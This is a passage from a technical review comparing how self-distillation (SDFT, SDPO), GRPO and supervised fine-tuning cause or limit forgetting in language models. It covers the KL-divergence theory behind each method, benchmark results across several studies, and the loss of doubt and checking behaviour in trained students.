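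*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a similar pair of old and new behaviours. SFT on new examples alone eventually gives the old behaviour no weight, while mixing in a given fraction of old examples keeps its weight at that fraction. Reverse KL preserves the old behaviour because the target includes that behaviour. A self-teacher does not guarantee this, because its predictions include an old behaviour only if the model still shows it after seeing the privileged context.

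One result from Chen and colleagues complicates the nearest-policy argument. They fine-tuned models on correct answers that the starting model had written, which in theory should lead to the nearest successful policy. But a one-billion-parameter Llama trained this way on general knowledge lost 34.6 points on other tasks and ended up much further from the starting model than with GRPO (a KL divergence of 39.3, compared with 4.1). This is probably because the data contained at most five answers per question, so the model learned those particular answers rather than how often it would normally give each one. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting in the Qwen models where they tried it.

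Distance doesn't explain all of their results. SFT on the larger model's answers moved the same Llama further, to 48.4, but it lost only 28.9 points. Across their experiments with small models, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, although each correlation came from only six models.

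Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, give a third explanation. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. By the end, the model trained with SFT scored an average of 10.4 points below its best on each task, and the model trained with GRPO scored 2.3 points below. They point out that GRPO does not change the model when all of its attempts at a question earn the same reward, while SFT pushes it towards the given answer every time, so GRPO makes fewer changes that could disturb old skills. They describe this explanation as "empirically motivated instead of formally proven".

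Chen and colleagues tested a related idea with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that does not compare attempts within a group. It reinforces every correct answer, even when all the attempts are correct. The model trained this way still forgot little, but it also learned much less, gaining 7.5 points on Countdown compared with 60.4 for GRPO, and a model that changes less has less opportunity to forget. *RL's Razor* gives stronger evidence against one version of the reward explanation. On the chemistry questions, a method that learned only from the model's correct answers behaved like GRPO, while an off-policy method that also used wrong answers behaved like SFT.

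However, Lai and colleagues' results show that on-policy text is not always enough to prevent forgetting. Training with ReMax, another on-policy reinforcement learning method, lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, by 12.1 points when the model reasoned before answering, while GRPO raised it by 0.8. Removing GRPO's KL penalty hardly changed the model's average score on the seven tasks, but its score on a test of whether it reports objects that are not in a picture fell from 86.6% before training to 74.2%. The penalty may therefore protect some behaviours that the training tasks do not measure.

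The three explanations have different implications for self-distillation:

| Source | What limits forgetting | Implication for self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| *RL's Razor* | A small KL divergence from the starting model | Retention depends on how far the privileged context shifts the self-teacher's predictions |
| Chen and colleagues | Text from the current model | Old skills should largely survive |
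| Lai and colleagues | No update when all attempts earn the same reward | This protection is absent, because the self-teacher can change any answer, right or wrong |

### The self-teacher and the nearest successful policy

*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-distillation lacks reinforcement learning's bias towards solutions close to the starting model. The student trains on its own text, but it moves towards the self-teacher's predictions, and matching those need not be the smallest change that leads to success.

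Their Theorem 1 compares two policies with the same success rate. Let P₀ be the starting model and P_B the policy that a student would have if it matched the self-teacher's target exactly. Let Q† be the policy closest to P₀ among all those that succeed as often as P_B. Then

KL( P_B ‖ P₀ ) − KL( Q† ‖ P₀ ) = average over answers from P_B of Σ KL( B_t ‖ q†_t ), summed over positions t

Here B_t and q†_t are the two policies' next-token probabilities at position t. The right-hand side is never negative, and is zero only if the policies agree at every position that P_B reaches. Any disagreement between the self-teacher's target and the nearest policy at those positions therefore adds distance.

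The four answers from earlier show what this extra distance can contain. Suppose training raises the success rate from 40% to 80%. The self-teacher's probabilities here are invented for illustration:

| Answer | Starting model | Nearest policy with 80% success | Possible self-teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, after checking | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Right, given directly | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| First wrong answer | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
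| Second wrong answer | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 0 | 0.33 nats | 1.03 nats |

The nearest policy doubles the probability of each right answer and cuts that of each wrong answer to a third. The proportions within each group stay the same, so three quarters of its right answers still include a check. The self-teacher is given the solution and has little need to check, so only one in eight of its right answers includes a check. Despite this difference, both policies would score 80% on a test of accuracy.

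The proof splits the self-teacher's distance into two parts. For any answer,

ln( P_B / P₀ ) = ln( P_B / Q† ) + ln( Q† / P₀ )

The last term is ln 2 for every right answer and ln ⅓ for every wrong one, so its average depends only on the success rate. With 80% success it is 0.8 × 0.69 − 0.2 × 1.10 = 0.33 nats, which is exactly the nearest policy's distance. The average of the other term is the KL divergence between the self-teacher and the nearest policy:

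0.10 · ln( 0.10 / 0.60 ) + 0.70 · ln( 0.70 / 0.20 ) = 0.70 nats

The two wrong answers add nothing because both policies give them the same probabilities. The 0.70 is the difference between 1.03 and 0.33. The KL divergence between two policies over whole answers is a sum of divergences at each token, which gives the form in the theorem.

Of the policies that always succeed, the one nearest the starting model makes a token more likely only if that token improves the starting model's chance of finishing correctly. If writing "let me check" raises that chance from 40% to 60%, the phrase becomes 1.5 times as likely. The self-teacher instead predicts what a model that already has the solution would write, so it may make the phrase less likely even when checking would help the student.

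These distances are measured from the trained model, while the best predictor of forgetting in *RL's Razor* is the divergence measured from the original model. Wang and colleagues also prove a version of the result for that direction. Measured this way, the nearest policy in the example is 0.38 nats away and the self-teacher is 0.79 nats away.

The theorem's proof uses only the success rate of P_B, so the same equation applies to a model trained with GRPO or SFT. The theorem shows that self-distillation is not guaranteed to reach the nearest successful policy, but it does not show that self-distillation moves a model further than GRPO does. In Wang and colleagues' own training runs, however, SDPO did drift further and forget more. They also assume that, at equal success on the new task, a larger KL divergence always means more forgetting, an assumption that Chen and colleagues' results do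 not consistently support.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that SDFT's self-teacher stays closer to the original model than SFT does. This is compatible with the theorem, since the self-teacher could still be further away than necessary. Their figure of 0.68 nats is hard to compare with the theoretical minimum. If the divergence covers whole answers, a policy that always succeeds must be at least ln(1 / 0.42) = 0.87 nats from one that succeeds 42% of the time. The reported 0.68 is below that minimum, so it is probably a different quantity, such as an average per token.

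### What a student learns from a teacher that knows more

The student often can't match the self-teacher, as the example has so far assumed it can, because the self-teacher's predictions depend on information that the student never receives. Suppose a problem has two equally good solutions, one by factoring and one by a formula, and the self-teacher's prompt includes one of them at random. The self-teacher gives "Factor" a probability of 0.9 as the opening word when its prompt includes the factoring solution, and 0.1 when it includes the formula. The student receives the same question in both cases, so it has to use the same probabilities for both.

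Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, and Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, prove what happens under forward KL. If q_c is the self-teacher's prediction with context c, q̄ the average of those predictions and p the student's own prediction, then

average over c of KL( q_c ‖ p ) = KL( q̄ ‖ p ) + I

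The student can reduce the first term on the right to zero by matching the average, but it cannot reduce I, the mutual information, which measures how much the self-teacher's next token depends on the hidden context. In the example, the student learns to start with "Factor" half the time, and a loss of 0.37 nats remains however long it trains. Its choice of opening is less certain than the self-teacher's was with either solution. Uncertainty here is a spread of probability over tokens, and it does not mean that the model will tell a user it is unsure.

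Averaging removes what is particular to each solution but keeps what all the solutions have in common. If every solution makes the self-teacher skip its checks, the student can copy that change completely. The mutual information for that choice would be zero, but the student would still check less often. A low remaining loss therefore doesn't show that the student has kept its old behaviour.

The direction of KL also affects which behaviours the student keeps. Suppose the self-teacher checks its work with probability 0.30 under one context and 0.003 under another, equally common one. Forward KL leads the student to the arithmetic average, about 0.15. Reverse KL leads it to the geometric average, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, which is about 0.035. Under reverse KL, a context that almost eliminates a behaviour can therefore make it much rarer in the student, even if other contexts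 preserve it.

Training on a self-teacher that always succeeds may not improve the student. *PAST* (2026) proves this with a task in which the model writes a string of zeros and ones and succeeds only if they are all the same. The student picks each digit at random, so with ten digits it succeeds on average once in 512 attempts. The self-teacher sees the last digit of the student's attempt and repeats it throughout, which always works. But that digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the self-teacher's predictions average 50–50 at every position. The student's predictions are already 50–50, so training doesn't change them. SDFT's self-teacher reached perfect accuracy on tool use with the context in its prompt, but that alone does not show that the student can learn the skill.

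The self-teacher's extra knowledge matters most where the student fails. Hossain and colleagues interrupted a 1.7-billion-parameter model's attempts at mathematics problems and had it continue with or without the reference solution. When the original attempt had ended in a wrong answer, the model reached the right one 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. When the original attempt had ended correctly, the figures were 99% and 95%. About 72% of the attempts in OPSD's training at this size had no confirmed right answer, many because they hit the length limit. Most of the training therefore used the kind of attempt on which the student is least able to reproduce what the self-teacher does.

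Yang and colleagues argue that the mismatch also does damage over time. Each training step uses one particular solution, which pulls the student away from the average. These pulls cancel out on average, but a network trained step by step does not necessarily return to where it would have been without them. When they applied OPSD to an eight-billion-parameter model that handles images, accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then declined. The model also increasingly referred to a "reference solution" that was not in its prompt.

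Noise in individual steps may contribute to this habit, but averaging alone could produce it. Every version of the self-teacher's prompt contains a reference solution, so all versions share the tendency to mention one. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) suggests judging context by how much it presupposes the solution. By that standard, a complete solution is riskier than, say, an error message.

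### Behaviours that the new task never calls for

The theory mostly describes changes on the new task, but many deployment behaviours appear only on other prompts. Two models could answer every chemistry problem with identical probabilities, and so have zero KL divergence on that task, while one refuses requests for malware and the other complies.

Including a few harmful requests in the measurement would not help much. Suppose they make up one prompt in a thousand, and the model's refusal rate on them falls from 98% to 50%. If we count each reply only as a refusal or not, the KL divergence on those prompts is about 0.60 nats. Averaged over all the prompts, it is 0.0006 nats, far less than the 0.33 nats that even the nearest successful policy moved in the earlier example.

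A stronger guarantee requires prompts that call for the old behaviour. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the KL divergence on an earlier task's own text limits how much performance on that task can fall. Ordinary GRPO computes its KL penalty only on prompts from the new task, so the penalty provides no such limit.

Some evidence suggests that staying close to the original model on the new task also limits changes elsewhere. *RL's Razor* compared how models internally represented unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, models scored 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT. But the researchers say they cannot explain why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old abilities, and none of their six benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. Chen and colleagues included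 two safety datasets among their five other tasks, but their main results average all five, so a ten-point fall on one safety dataset would lower the reported score by only two points.

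## Training comparisons that measure forgetting

Researchers test these predictions by training copies of one model with different methods and comparing their scores on the new task and on older ones. The developers of SDFT and SDPO made the first such comparisons and found little forgetting. Wang and colleagues then found severe forgetting with SDPO. In late 2026, other groups showed that the results depend heavily on the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the model's weights.

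### SDFT against supervised fine-tuning

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three skills: answering undergraduate chemistry questions, calling software tools and answering clinical questions. To measure retention, they averaged six benchmarks that cover common sense, general knowledge, common misconceptions, programming and instruction-following. The original model averaged 65.5% on these. In the first experiment, a separate copy of the model learned each skill:

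| Skill | Score before training | After SFT | After SDFT | Old benchmarks after SFT | Old benchmarks after SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1% | 66.2% | 70.2% | 53.4% | 64.5% |
| Tool use | 42.9% | 63.2% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 65.4% |
| Medicine | 30.1% | 35.5% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 65.4% |

Models learned more with SDFT than with SFT in every case and lost at most one point overall on the old benchmarks. After chemistry training, the overall loss was one point, but the instruction-following score fell from 74.3% to 66.8% while the programming score rose from 65.8% to 68.9%. SFT lowered the instruction-following score much further, to 35.3%.

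Shenfeld and colleagues then trained a single model on all three skills, one after another. With SDFT, the model learned each new skill and kept the earlier ones, while with SFT, each skill declined as soon as training moved on to the next. On the new tasks, SDFT kept its advantage over SFT and the original model at every number of attempts per question they tried, up to 128, so it had not narrowed the model to a few approaches.

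These gains could come from having a good teacher, regardless of whether the teacher or the student writes the training text. To check, the researchers had the self-teacher write answers to the tool-use questions in advance and trained students on those answers. These students did better than students trained with ordinary SFT but worse than those trained with SDFT, where the student writes the text.

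This off-policy version resembles an older method, also called SDFT, which Yang, Pang and colleagues introduced in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024). Before training begins, the model rewrites each training answer in its own words. Ordinary fine-tuning then uses this fixed set of rewritten answers. According to *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the aim was to narrow the gap between the training text and what the model would write itself. The 2026 method instead generates new text as the model changes.

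Many datasets contain answers without any reasoning, and SFT on them can make a reasoning model reason less. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the medical questions with Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model. Its accuracy was 31.2% before training, 23.5% after SFT and 43.7% after SDFT. Its average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 with SFT, but only to 4,180 with SDFT. The researchers treat length as a sign that the model still reasons in depth, but length does not measure whether the model still checks its work or expresses doubt.

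The experiment on new facts used encyclopedia articles about natural disasters of 2025. The table gives the share of questions that each model answered correctly. An answer to a direct question counted as correct only if every detail was right. An indirect question might ask which countries needed international aid that year, and no single article contains the answer.

| Method | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
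|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles' text | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Original model with the right article in its prompt | 91% | 100% |

SDFT's larger lead on indirect questions suggests that the SDFT model could use the facts more flexibly than the SFT model, which had learned particular answers. Shenfeld and colleagues report retention scores for the three skills but not for this experiment.

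These results are for models large enough to learn well from their prompts; at 3 billion parameters, SDFT did worse than SFT on chemistry. The comparisons also leave out GRPO. For each method, Shenfeld and colleagues tried several learning rates, batch sizes (the number of examples per training step) and training lengths, and kept the run with the best score on the new task. They didn't consider forgetting when choosing runs, so the SFT runs they kept may show more forgetting than necessary.

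### SDPO against GRPO

In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) compared SDPO with GRPO on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. They trained Qwen3-8B on 131 problems from early 2025, using half of each problem's tests for training and the full set to measure progress. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers.

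The researchers then tested the trained models on other tasks. They included a third model, trained by SFT on the self-teacher's successful answers:

| Test | Before training | SFT on self-teacher's answers | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 83.9 | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| ArenaHard (difficult user requests) | 14.0 | 11.2 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 8.9 | 10.8 | 11.1 |
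| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 61.9 | 62.3 | 62.9 |
| Average | 43.5 | 41.4 | 41.8 | 42.4 |

The model learned more with SDPO than with GRPO and forgot slightly less, although the averages differed by only 0.6 points. Both methods left its knowledge almost unchanged but lowered its creative writing score by about a fifth.

On tasks without error messages, SDPO's self-teacher received a successful attempt instead. Across four sciences and tool use, with two models, this version averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, and its answers were less than a third as long. Hübotter and colleagues regard the shorter answers as an improvement, since GRPO's long answers often repeated calculations and contained filler such as "Hmm" and "Wait". But these words can also mark genuine doubt, and accuracy scores do not distinguish doubt from filler.

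### Four subjects, one after another

Wang and colleagues also gave the self-teacher a successful attempt. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, first separately and then one after another in that order. In one version of SDPO, the self-teacher's weights stayed frozen, and in another they moved 5% of the way towards the student's after every step.

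When the model trained on one subject, SDPO often improved its score in that subject more than GRPO did. With a frozen self-teacher, SDPO training on mathematics raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 32.71% to 56.42%, compared with 44.67% for GRPO. Training on code with SDPO raised the score on a separate set of programming problems from 46.73% to 60.12%, while GRPO left it almost unchanged at 46.81%. However, SDPO's mathematics training also lowered the score on logic puzzles from 81.62% to 74.50%, while GRPO's lowered it only to 80.82%.

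SDPO training on science alone raised the AIME score to 55.63%, so some of the gain in mathematics had little to do with practising mathematics. One possible reason is that the model learned to write shorter answers. The training runs cut answers off at 14,336 tokens, and if the tests had a similar limit, a model that wrote more briefly would finish more of its answers.

The sequence of four subjects reversed the ranking. These are the scores for Qwen3-4B-Thinking after the last stage:

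| Test | Before training | GRPO | SDPO, frozen self-teacher | SDPO, fast-moving self-teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME) | 32.71 | 57.29 | 34.38 | 0.00 |
| Science | 50.54 | 61.85 | 70.71 | 0.00 |
| Tool use | 48.90 | 57.72 | 9.93 | 0.00 |
| Coding | 56.39 | 64.68 | 61.77 | 0.00 |
| Logic puzzles | 81.62 | 89.52 | 72.15 | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | 86.02 | 88.70 | 84.20 | 0.18 |
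| Average of all ten benchmarks | 61.60 | 69.90 | 52.55 | 0.02 |

GRPO finished above the starting model on all ten benchmarks. SDPO with a frozen self-teacher lost nearly all of its gain in mathematics but kept its gain in science, where it did better than GRPO.

Part of the collapse in tool use happened while the model was training on tool use, so ordinary forgetting cannot explain all of it. The score fell from 48.49% to 37.35% during that stage, then to 9.93% during the coding stage. SDPO had raised the score to 55.51% when the model trained only on tool use, so the two earlier stages had evidently left the model unable to learn the skill through SDPO.

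The fast-moving version points to a possible cause. Mathematics and science tasks required the model to box its final answer with the command "\boxed", but tool use requires a different format. During the tool-use stage, the model began to write "\boxed" repeatedly, and all its scores fell to almost zero. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which the student writes the command too often, the self-teacher inherits the tendency through the student's weights, and the self-teacher's predictions then reinforce it in the student. Replacing tool use with coding in the third stage avoided the general collapse, but the tool-use score still fell to 0.74%.

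Layout probably affected other results too. Before training, a second model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, scored 14.71% on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions on which guessing would score 25%. Many of its answers were probably unfinished or in a form that the scoring program could not read. SDPO training on mathematics then lowered its score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 56.75% to 2.97%. A model that had lost its knowledge but could still present an answer would score much higher by guessing. Unreadable answers still fail the user, but the problem may be easier to fix than lost knowledge.

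The size of the loss also varied between models:

| Model | Subjects in sequence | Average before | After GRPO | After SDPO, frozen self-teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4 | 61.60 | 69.90 | 52.55 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 3 | 51.61 | 71.84 | 11.63 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 4 | 46.03 | 59.88 | 45.62 |

On Olmo-3-7B-Think, SDPO ended close to where it began, with gains in science and coding and losses elsewhere. GRPO also caused some forgetting, with one benchmark ending below its starting point on each of the last two models. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the score on a second test of tool use fell from 83.12% to 75.42%. Wang and colleagues also trained that model with SFT, after which it scored 0% on every benchmark. SDPO therefore did better than SFT and worse than GRPO, which is compatible with the finding that SDFT forgets less than SFT.

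### Which older tasks suffer most

Wang and colleagues report that SDPO does the most damage to tasks that are moderately similar to the training task. To measure similarity, they used another model to turn each benchmark's questions into vectors, then calculated the distance between the two collections. The table shows some of their examples for the frozen self-teacher, with changes in percentage points. A smaller distance means more similar questions.

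| Training subject | Test | Distance | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME | 0.006 | +23.71 |
| Coding | Other programming problems | 0.037 | +13.39 |
| Mathematics | GPQA | 0.067 | −4.22 |
| Mathematics | Logic puzzles | 0.220 | −7.12 |
| Science | Logic puzzles | 0.327 | +8.18 |
| Tool use | Logic puzzles | 0.433 | +4.86 |

Their explanation is that training changes how the model responds to questions like those in the training set. Tasks very similar to the training set benefit, and very different ones are largely unaffected. Tasks in between are similar enough for training to change the model's responses, but too different for those changes to help.

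The evidence for this pattern is thin. Wang and colleagues list six examples of forgetting at intermediate distances, and four of them are results on GPQA after different kinds of training. Their three examples at large distances all use the same logic puzzles. The results may reflect something particular to those two tests. The logic puzzles give the pattern some support, because scores on them dropped after training on a closer subject and rose after training on more distant ones. But the subjects also differ in ways that the distance does not capture. Wang and colleagues also included no tests of refusals or admissions of ignorance, so we don't know where either would fall on the measure.

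### Repeating the comparisons with other settings

Joshi, Srebro and Malach argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) that SFT looks bad partly because researchers choose its settings badly. They repeated Shenfeld and colleagues' tool-use experiment with the same model. Compared with the settings that maximised tool-use accuracy, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered SFT's tool-use score by 1.03 points, equivalent to one question on the 97-question test, but preserved 9.27 points on older abilities.

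They found the same when training on two tasks in sequence. With gentler settings in the second stage, SFT on chemistry and then tool use preserved chemistry and general abilities about as well as SDFT. They also retested the case where Chen and colleagues had seen the most forgetting from SFT, an eight-billion-parameter Llama trained on general knowledge. With different settings, SFT matched GRPO on the new task and lost essentially nothing elsewhere.

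Joshi and colleagues propose choosing settings by adding the two changes together:

U = (new-task score after training − before) + (average old-task score after training − before)

In Shenfeld and colleagues' tool-use experiment, SFT gained 20.3 points on the new task and lost 9.5 on the old ones, so U is 10.8. SDFT gained 27.7 and lost 0.1, so U is 27.6. When Joshi and colleagues chose the settings of both methods by this rule, SFT became "highly competitive" with SDFT. SDFT was less sensitive to its settings, but at high learning rates it too forgot a great deal and gained little.

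The rule averages nine categories of older ability, so it still allows a serious loss in any one of them, such as the ability to refuse harmful requests. A developer could avoid this by setting a separate limit on the loss of each behaviour the model must keep.

Their results weaken the view that on-policy text is what prevents forgetting, since models trained with SFT, which uses none, can forget very little. On-policy text could still help if it limits forgetting across a wide range of settings, because a developer may not be able to test every old ability after every run.

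Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, trained the same Qwen2.5 model as the original experiment, on chemistry questions from the same source. SDFT reached 71.0% on chemistry, close to the original 70.2%, but the average score on the six older benchmarks fell by 4.5 points, compared with one point in the original. The setups differ in at least one way, since Talaei and colleagues kept the self-teacher's weights frozen. Hübotter, who worked on both SDFT and SDPO, is a co-author of the 2026 paper.

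Off-policy distillation, in which the self-teacher wrote the text, lost 6.6 points. The gap between on-policy and off-policy training was 2.1 points, whereas the gap between SDFT and SFT in the original chemistry experiment was 11.1. The original SFT used answers from GPT-4o, a different model, so most of SDFT's apparent advantage may come from training on text in the model's own style, and a smaller part from keeping that text up to date. The SDPO experiment is consistent with this, since SFT on the self-teacher's answers ended only one point below SDPO on the held-out tests. No study has varied the two factors separately while holding every other setting constant.

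Talaei and colleagues' own method caused the least forgetting, a loss of 1.4 points. The student generates most of the text, and the self-teacher takes over at tokens where their predictions differ sharply. The resulting text is less on-policy than SDFT's, so more on-policy text did not mean less forgetting in this experiment.

Self-distillation has also failed to improve reasoning models on problems they cannot yet solve. Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026), in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, collected 1,533 mathematics problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed in all 16 attempts. They trained the model on worked solutions from a stronger model, using SFT and on-policy self-distillation with nine learning rates each. Neither method produced a better model than the original. Blending the trained weights with the original ones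 improved the results of both methods, and self-distillation then lost its advantage over SFT.

Wu and colleagues also taught the model 1,125 invented facts about a fictional world. SFT taught it nearly all of them but damaged its performance in mathematics competitions. Self-distillation preserved that performance almost perfectly but taught it fewer facts. Forward KL taught many more facts than reverse KL, as expected from its stronger push towards unlikely tokens. In the experiment with the 2025 disasters, by contrast, SDFT taught the model more than SFT did. However, Wu and colleagues used a much smaller model and mixed the facts with mathematics in its training data.

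### Why the main results disagree

The three main studies differ in many ways at once:

| | Shenfeld and colleagues | Hübotter and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | SDFT with SFT | SDPO with GRPO | SDPO with GRPO |
| Main models | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B and Olmo-3-7B, several versions |
| Privileged context | A demonstration | Error messages and the model's own successes | The model's own successes |
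| Longest sequence | 3 tasks | 1 task | 4 tasks |
| Self-teacher | Slow moving average | Slow moving average, or a blend with the starting model | Frozen, or moving at various speeds |
| Tests of older skills | Six general benchmarks | Instructions, user requests, writing and knowledge | Earlier training tasks, related tests, logic and knowledge |

The number of tasks explains part of the disagreement between the two SDPO studies. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, SDPO and GRPO had nearly equal averages after training on mathematics (64.26% and 64.47%) and again after science (66.97% and 66.89%). After the third stage, SDPO fell to 59.00% while GRPO rose to 69.12%. Hübotter and colleagues tested retention after a single task, so their result is compatible with this one. However, SDFT kept its skills through three tasks, so training on a longer sequence does not always cause forgetting.

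The effect also depends on the model. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, training on mathematics alone with SDPO lowered the average from 51.61% to 34.85%, while GRPO raised it to 53.55%. SDPO also lowered all eight scores that Wang and colleagues report for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct after mathematics training. The two reasoning models did much better in the first stage. Wang and colleagues ran the same procedure on all of these models, so they tested the difference between them directly, but the reason for it is unknown.

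The self-teacher's update speed explains the total collapse but not why SDPO did worse than GRPO, since SDPO also did worse with a frozen teacher. Continuous updates have other effects, which depend on the task and the update speed.

Nobody has isolated the effect of the privileged context on retention. Hübotter and colleagues compared several kinds of context, but measured only performance on the programming task. The student scored 48.3% when the context combined error messages with a successful attempt, and 39.9% when it contained error messages alone. It would take a run that changes only the context to find out whether a demonstration from another model preserves old skills better or worse than one of the model's own successes.

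The choice of which older skills to test could also change a comparison's result. In the four-subject sequence, SDPO's knowledge score fell by less than two points while its tool-use score fell by 39. A study that tested only knowledge would have reported mild forgetting. Instruction-following and knowledge make up half of Hübotter and colleagues' held-out tests, and none of those tests involves calling tools. No group has run both sets of tests on the same trained models.

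The least controlled difference is the learning rate. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Wang and colleagues used a rate of 0.00001 for SDPO and 0.000001 for GRPO, following the values SDPO's developers had used. SDPO also trained on four times as many questions per step. Both methods used AdamW, an algorithm that largely evens out differences in gradient size, so the learning rate mostly determines how far the weights move. A tenfold higher rate could by itself make SDPO change the model more than GRPO does. Wang and colleagues attribute SDPO's greater drift to its training target, in line with their theorem about excess KL divergence. They do not report a comparison at equal learning rates, which is the most important missing experiment given Joshi and colleagues' results with SFT.

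### The behaviours these tests leave out

The retention tests in the SDFT and SDPO papers and in Wang and colleagues' study mainly cover knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following. None of them measures whether the model still refuses harmful requests, or its calibration, which is how well its confidence matches how often it is right. TruthfulQA, one of Shenfeld and colleagues' six benchmarks, tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, but a model can do that without recognising the limits of its knowledge. Most of the other tests give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a model that stopped saying "I don't know" and guessed instead would score the same or better.

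Joshi and colleagues come closest to filling the gap. Two of their nine categories test safety, one with plainly harmful requests and the other with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. But their main comparisons combine these two categories with the other seven.

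## Experiments that isolate what the self-teacher leaves out

A self-teacher that has seen the solution is unlikely to write "wait" or "maybe", and training moves the student towards its predictions. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the student stops expressing doubt and whether that does any harm. Their students wrote fewer such words and solved fewer problems from the AIME mathematics competition. SDPO's developers, by contrast, had found that shorter reasoning went with higher accuracy.

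### How a solution changes the teacher's reasoning

Kim and colleagues define how informative a context is by how much it reduces uncertainty about the right response. If x is the question, c the context and y* an ideal correct response, the measure is

I(y*; c | x) = H(y* | x) − H(y* | x, c)

H is entropy, which is larger when more responses are plausible. If four responses are equally likely to be the ideal one, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. A hint that rules out two of them reduces the entropy to ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so it provides 0.69 nats of information. A solution that leaves only one response provides 1.39 nats.

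The researchers ranked contexts by this measure without calculating it, because nobody can list every possible response to a hard problem. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, and 100 mathematics problems that it solved in one to four of eight attempts. The model answered each problem with each of four kinds of context, and the researchers counted ten doubt words in its responses: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check".

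| Context | Correct | Average length (tokens) | Doubt words per answer | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Answer that the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The number of doubt words fell partly because the answers were shorter, but the number per 1,000 tokens also fell by two thirds. The rows are ordered from the least to the most informative context. Rewriting a solution or removing its reasoning cannot add information, so the full solution must come last. The order of the two middle rows is an assumption.

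The solution without its reasoning still contained the right answer and about 640 tokens of explanation, but the model reasoned at almost its usual length and expressed almost as much doubt as usual. Most of the doubt disappeared only when the prompt contained a complete line of reasoning to follow. Explicitly asking the model to express as much uncertainty as possible, while still giving it the full solution, raised the doubt count only from 8.8 to 31.4.

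Kim and colleagues also compared the student's and self-teacher's predictions token by token. The KL divergence between the two was above average at every doubt word they list, from about twice the average for the most common form of "Wait" to nearly seven times for one form of "Hmm". The training signal is therefore unusually strong where the student begins to recheck its work.

### Training on correct answers without the doubt

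To test whether the missing words matter, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on two sets of 800 correct answers. The model had written one set unaided and the other with the full solution in its prompt.

| Test | Before training | After training on unaided answers | After training on solution-guided answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.79% | 51.04% | 20.21% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.92% | 40.00% | 12.71% |
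| AMC 2023 (an easier competition) | 89.06% | 87.66% | 57.03% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems of mixed difficulty) | 92.19% | 90.93% | 65.52% |

Every training answer was correct and came from the model itself, yet training on the solution-guided set lowered the model's score by more than half on both AIME competitions. But the two sets differ in length as well as in how much doubt they express. The unaided answers averaged about 12,000 tokens and the solution-guided ones about 2,000, so the model may simply have learned to stop too early.

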